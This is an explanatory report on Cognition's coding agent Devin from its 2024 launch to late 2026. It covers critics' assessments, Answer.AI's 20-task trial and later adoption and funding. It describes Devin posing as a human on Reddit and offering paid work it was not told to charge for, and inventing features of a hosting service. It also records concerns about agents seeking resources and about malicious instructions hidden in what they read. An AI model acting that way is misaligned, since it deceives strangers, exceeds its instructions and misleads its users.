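Gergely Orosz thought that the launch had drawn almost as much attention from developers as ChatGPT's, and that the press coverage was exaggerated. By Cognition's own figures, Devin had failed to solve about six in seven of the benchmark's issues. Orosz expected a junior engineer to solve at least as many as Devin and a senior engineer to solve nearly all of them. That expectation is too high, because some of the benchmark's tests are unfair. But a tool that fails most of the time needs an engineer to check it, so Orosz saw Devin as closer to a copilot than a replacement.

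He also checked Cognition's website, an obvious place for the company to show that Devin could do an engineer's job, and found no sign that Devin had helped build it.

Orosz attributed the bold claim to competition from GitHub Copilot, which had reached the market years before most start-ups and was priced too low to undercut easily. He argued that developers had little reason to switch to a slightly better assistant from an unknown company, or to give one access to their code, but that a new company could get their attention by promising to replace engineers altogether. This plausibly explains why Cognition might exaggerate, but it has no bearing on how well Devin worked.

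Orosz responded to the fear about jobs with the example of COBOL, a 1959 programming language whose designers wanted business people to be able to write their own programs. Companies ended up hiring COBOL programmers instead. He expected AI to follow a similar course, with improved versions of Copilot and its rivals, rather than "AI developers", doing most of the work. His description of Devin as a work in progress was accurate, but he underestimated agents. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both put heavy resources into their own coding agents.

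### Mowshowitz on the risks

Mowshowitz was more impressed. In *On Devin*, he called Devin a clear advance on earlier agents and wanted to use it, but could not see how to do so safely. An agent with a shell can run any program, including one it has just downloaded from a stranger. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, a harmful program could reach their files, email and bank account. He suggested giving the agent a separate machine with no important passwords on it, but expected many people not to bother.

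Devin's sandbox dealt with part of this problem, but it did not protect passwords that users gave Devin, which it sometimes needed for its work. Cognition has since added more safeguards, some of which Wu described to Fortune's Wen Shao for *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (2026). Administrators choose which repositories and tools Cognition's newest agents can access, and network controls are meant to stop data from leaking if a model follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads.

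Mowshowitz also worried about ordinary bad engineering. An AI tends to do as it is told, even when a senior engineer would tell the manager that the project is a mistake. It may also write code that works today but that nobody can maintain.

His longer-term worry was where such agents would lead. An agent that plans around obstacles might seek money, computing power or influence if its goal required them. An agent that writes software could also help build a better AI, which could build a better one still. He said Devin did not yet pose this danger. He thought it could not build its own successor, though it would presumably help.

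Even Mowshowitz, a careful reader, confused two of Cognition's claims. He wrote that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork "13.8% of the time?!" and later referred to "13.8% of Upwork projects", but 13.8% was Devin's score on the SWE-bench benchmark. Cognition never published a success rate for freelance work, but its launch thread put the benchmark and the Upwork jobs side by side, which made them easy to confuse.

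### Mollick's test on Reddit

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, got access to Devin and asked it to go on Reddit and offer to build websites for people. He described this in *What just happened, what is happening next*, an April 2024 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing.

Devin worked on this for a couple of hours. It got past numerous problems, including the social rules for posting on a Reddit forum, and posted an advertisement in which it pretended to be a person and offered to do the work for a fee. Mollick had not told it to charge. He took the post down as Devin was starting to reply to people who had responded, because he was worried that it would begin billing them.

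This is good evidence for Cognition's claim that Devin could pursue a loosely defined goal for hours on a site that its makers had not prepared for it. But Mollick knew that Devin could not have completed all the work it was taking on. If he had not been watching, strangers might have paid for websites that never arrived. He wrote that Devin often made mistakes and got stuck, and that it was "not yet close to human performance".

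Mollick attributed Devin's limits to the models behind it, which he described as in the same class as GPT-4. He expected agents to stay useful but limited unless the next generation of models was much better.

### The waitlist

Anyone else who wanted to test Devin had to apply through a waitlist. Cognition said Devin was in early access "as we ramp up capacity". This explanation is believable, since an agent may call an expensive model hundreds of times on one task and Cognition was very small. But for nine months, the waitlist also let the company choose who could test its claims.

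Outsiders could check Devin's benchmark edits and study the videos, but neither would show how Devin handled a task that Cognition had not chosen. Some people with access tried such tasks and published what they saw. Every's *Coding With Devin* (2024), for example, is a user's account of a week with the agent. But each report covered only a few tasks, and readers without access could not repeat them. When Answer.AI's staff later looked for detailed accounts of people using Devin, they found few, despite plenty of enthusiasm on Twitter.

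Other developers responded by building their own versions. The Batch's *Autonomous Coding Agents, Instability at Stability AI, Mamba Mania* described two open-source ones in April 2024. OpenDevin, now called OpenHands, was meant to match Devin's interface and could use more than 100 models. Devika could use models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or smaller ones running on the user's own computer. Within weeks of Devin's launch, anyone could try a similar agent and see its failures. How quickly these versions appeared suggests that Devin's workspace was not hard to copy, though a similar interface doesn't guarantee similar results.

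In April 2024, before Devin had been tested more widely, Cognition raised money at a valuation of $2 billion, nearly six times that of its previous round. That December, Shrivastava and Nieva were still asking in Forbes whether the valuation reflected a breakthrough or "just more AI hype".

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024 at $500 a month, 25 times the price of Copilot. At that price, customers would want it to finish work, not just suggest code. In January 2025, Husain and colleagues published the most detailed independent test of whether Devin finished the work it was given.

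They used Devin for a month on 20 tasks from their own work at Answer.AI. The first two went well. Devin copied data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, guiding its user through the menus where it needed permission, and built a planet tracker for a colleague who gave all his instructions by phone. This encouraged the team to give it more work. Of the 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

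| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The three successes include both early wins, so Devin succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks, which was to research how to build a chat bot. Its sample code was not fully correct, but the user had only wanted the general idea. Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, which is what most engineers work on.

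One failure shows why a quick look at Devin's work was not enough. A user asked it to gather every example from a gallery of small web applications into a text file for language models to read. Devin made a separate file for each example and then combined them, an approach the user liked and had not thought of. The result looked complete, but on closer reading the user found that Devin had not followed the instruction to separate the examples with tags. It had also added a text-handling package, although the project already used a different one, and a testing tool that the project did not use.

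Checking and repairing Devin's work could take longer than doing it by hand. On another task, a user spent several hours trying to get Devin's feature to work, then gave up and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes.

Mowshowitz was also right to worry about agents that never object to a bad plan. Husain and colleagues asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, but the hosting service did not allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway did not have. The team counted the result as inconclusive because the request was at fault, but an engineer who read the documentation should have pointed that out.

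The 15% success rate is close to Devin's SWE-bench score, but the two are hardly comparable, because the tasks and the marking were different and the underlying models probably were too. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The staff also marked their own tasks, without fixed criteria. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, which Answer.AI makes and which would have appeared less often in a model's training data than more popular tools. This made the trial harder but not unfair, because many companies have their own tools. Husain had also found those tools easier to use with Cursor, where the user guides the AI in smaller steps.

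The team was most troubled that it could not predict which tasks Devin would complete successfully. If Devin had reliably handled one kind of task, customers could have used it only for that. Johno Whitaker, one of the three testers, found that it could do tasks so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself.

### How Cognition rated Devin in 2025

About 18 months after the launch, Cognition assessed Devin in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*. The company had tried to grade Devin on the kind of scale used for human engineers, and found that Devin didn't fit. Human engineers tend to be at a similar level across their skills, but Cognition rated Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". It also said that Devin could take on unlimited work but struggled with soft skills.

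The junior rating is more credible, since Cognition had good reason to avoid it. It also falls well short of the "fully autonomous" engineer described in the launch post. The senior rating is harder to accept because Devin had done so badly with existing code at Answer.AI, though its models had improved since then.

Devin's early uses help explain the rating. According to AI Engineer, which hosted a talk by Wu at its 2025 conference, Devin began as a specialized tool for migrations, in which a company moves old code to a newer system. Migrations suit an agent because they involve many similar changes, each of which the agent can test. Cognition then gave Devin a prepared copy of each customer's repository, with the necessary software installed, so it could run automatic checks on its changes. That made it useful as a "junior collaborator" on ordinary tasks with clear limits. Some of Cognition's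 most striking claims are still about migrations. In *More Devins in More Places*, Cognition, which sells Devin, reported that Mercedes-Benz had cut an eight-month modernization project to eight days. The eight months were presumably an estimate.

### Devin in late 2026

More people can now check Devin's work themselves, as it has a free plan and paid plans from $20 a month, according to the agent index run by Amplifying, a site that tracks AI coding tools. Amplifying also found that developers had merged 60.3% of Devin's roughly 63,600 pull requests in public repositories over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. This is far better than Answer.AI's results, but users choose which tasks to give Devin and can correct it along the way. Merging is also a weaker test than it sounds, because 95% of the merged changes had no review recorded on GitHub.

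Cognition now also uses Devin for much of its own engineering. Orosz had looked for signs of this in 2024 and found none. According to Summify's *Devin’s 80% Moment*, a summary of a podcast with Walden Yan, Devin's share of the commits in Cognition's repositories rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. Commits are saved sets of changes that can be trivial or important, so Devin did not necessarily do 80% of the work. The summary links the improvement to models that OpenAI and Anthropic released around the end of 2025. Mollick was right that Devin's limits depended largely on its models.

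A stronger example came in September 2026, when the Cognition engineer Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number that cryptographers had set as a public challenge. Lu had used Devin to develop and run the factoring software. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but outsiders cannot check how much of the work Devin did without guidance.

Cognition now sells Devin Bots, which divide a project among several Devin agents and supervise them for days or weeks. This resembles ahbond's prediction about herding bots, but Wu still gives people the final say. "Self-driving software is, I think, the direction that it's going," he told Shao, adding that it is "always up to the human where we're driving to". Wu thinks engineers will need more ways to direct agents and inspect their work as models improve, so the engineer's job will change but not disappear.

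Citigroup, where 14,000 engineers use Devin, has had a more mixed experience. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, said in October 2026 that Devin had made the bank's development more efficient. The bank had brought work in-house and cut its spending on outside technology suppliers by 30% in a year. Any jobs lost as a result would have been at those suppliers, so they would not appear in Citigroup's figures.

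On 3 December 2026, Cognition announced that it had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same figures, citing Bloomberg. Cognition had been valued at $26 billion in May and $48 billion in September, according to *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* (Rojas, 2026). Cognition put its annual revenue, projected from current sales, at more than $1.4 billion. Those sales are much better evidence that Devin is useful than the $2 billion valuation of April 2024, but customers are paying for a product that runs on far stronger models than the one in the launch videos.
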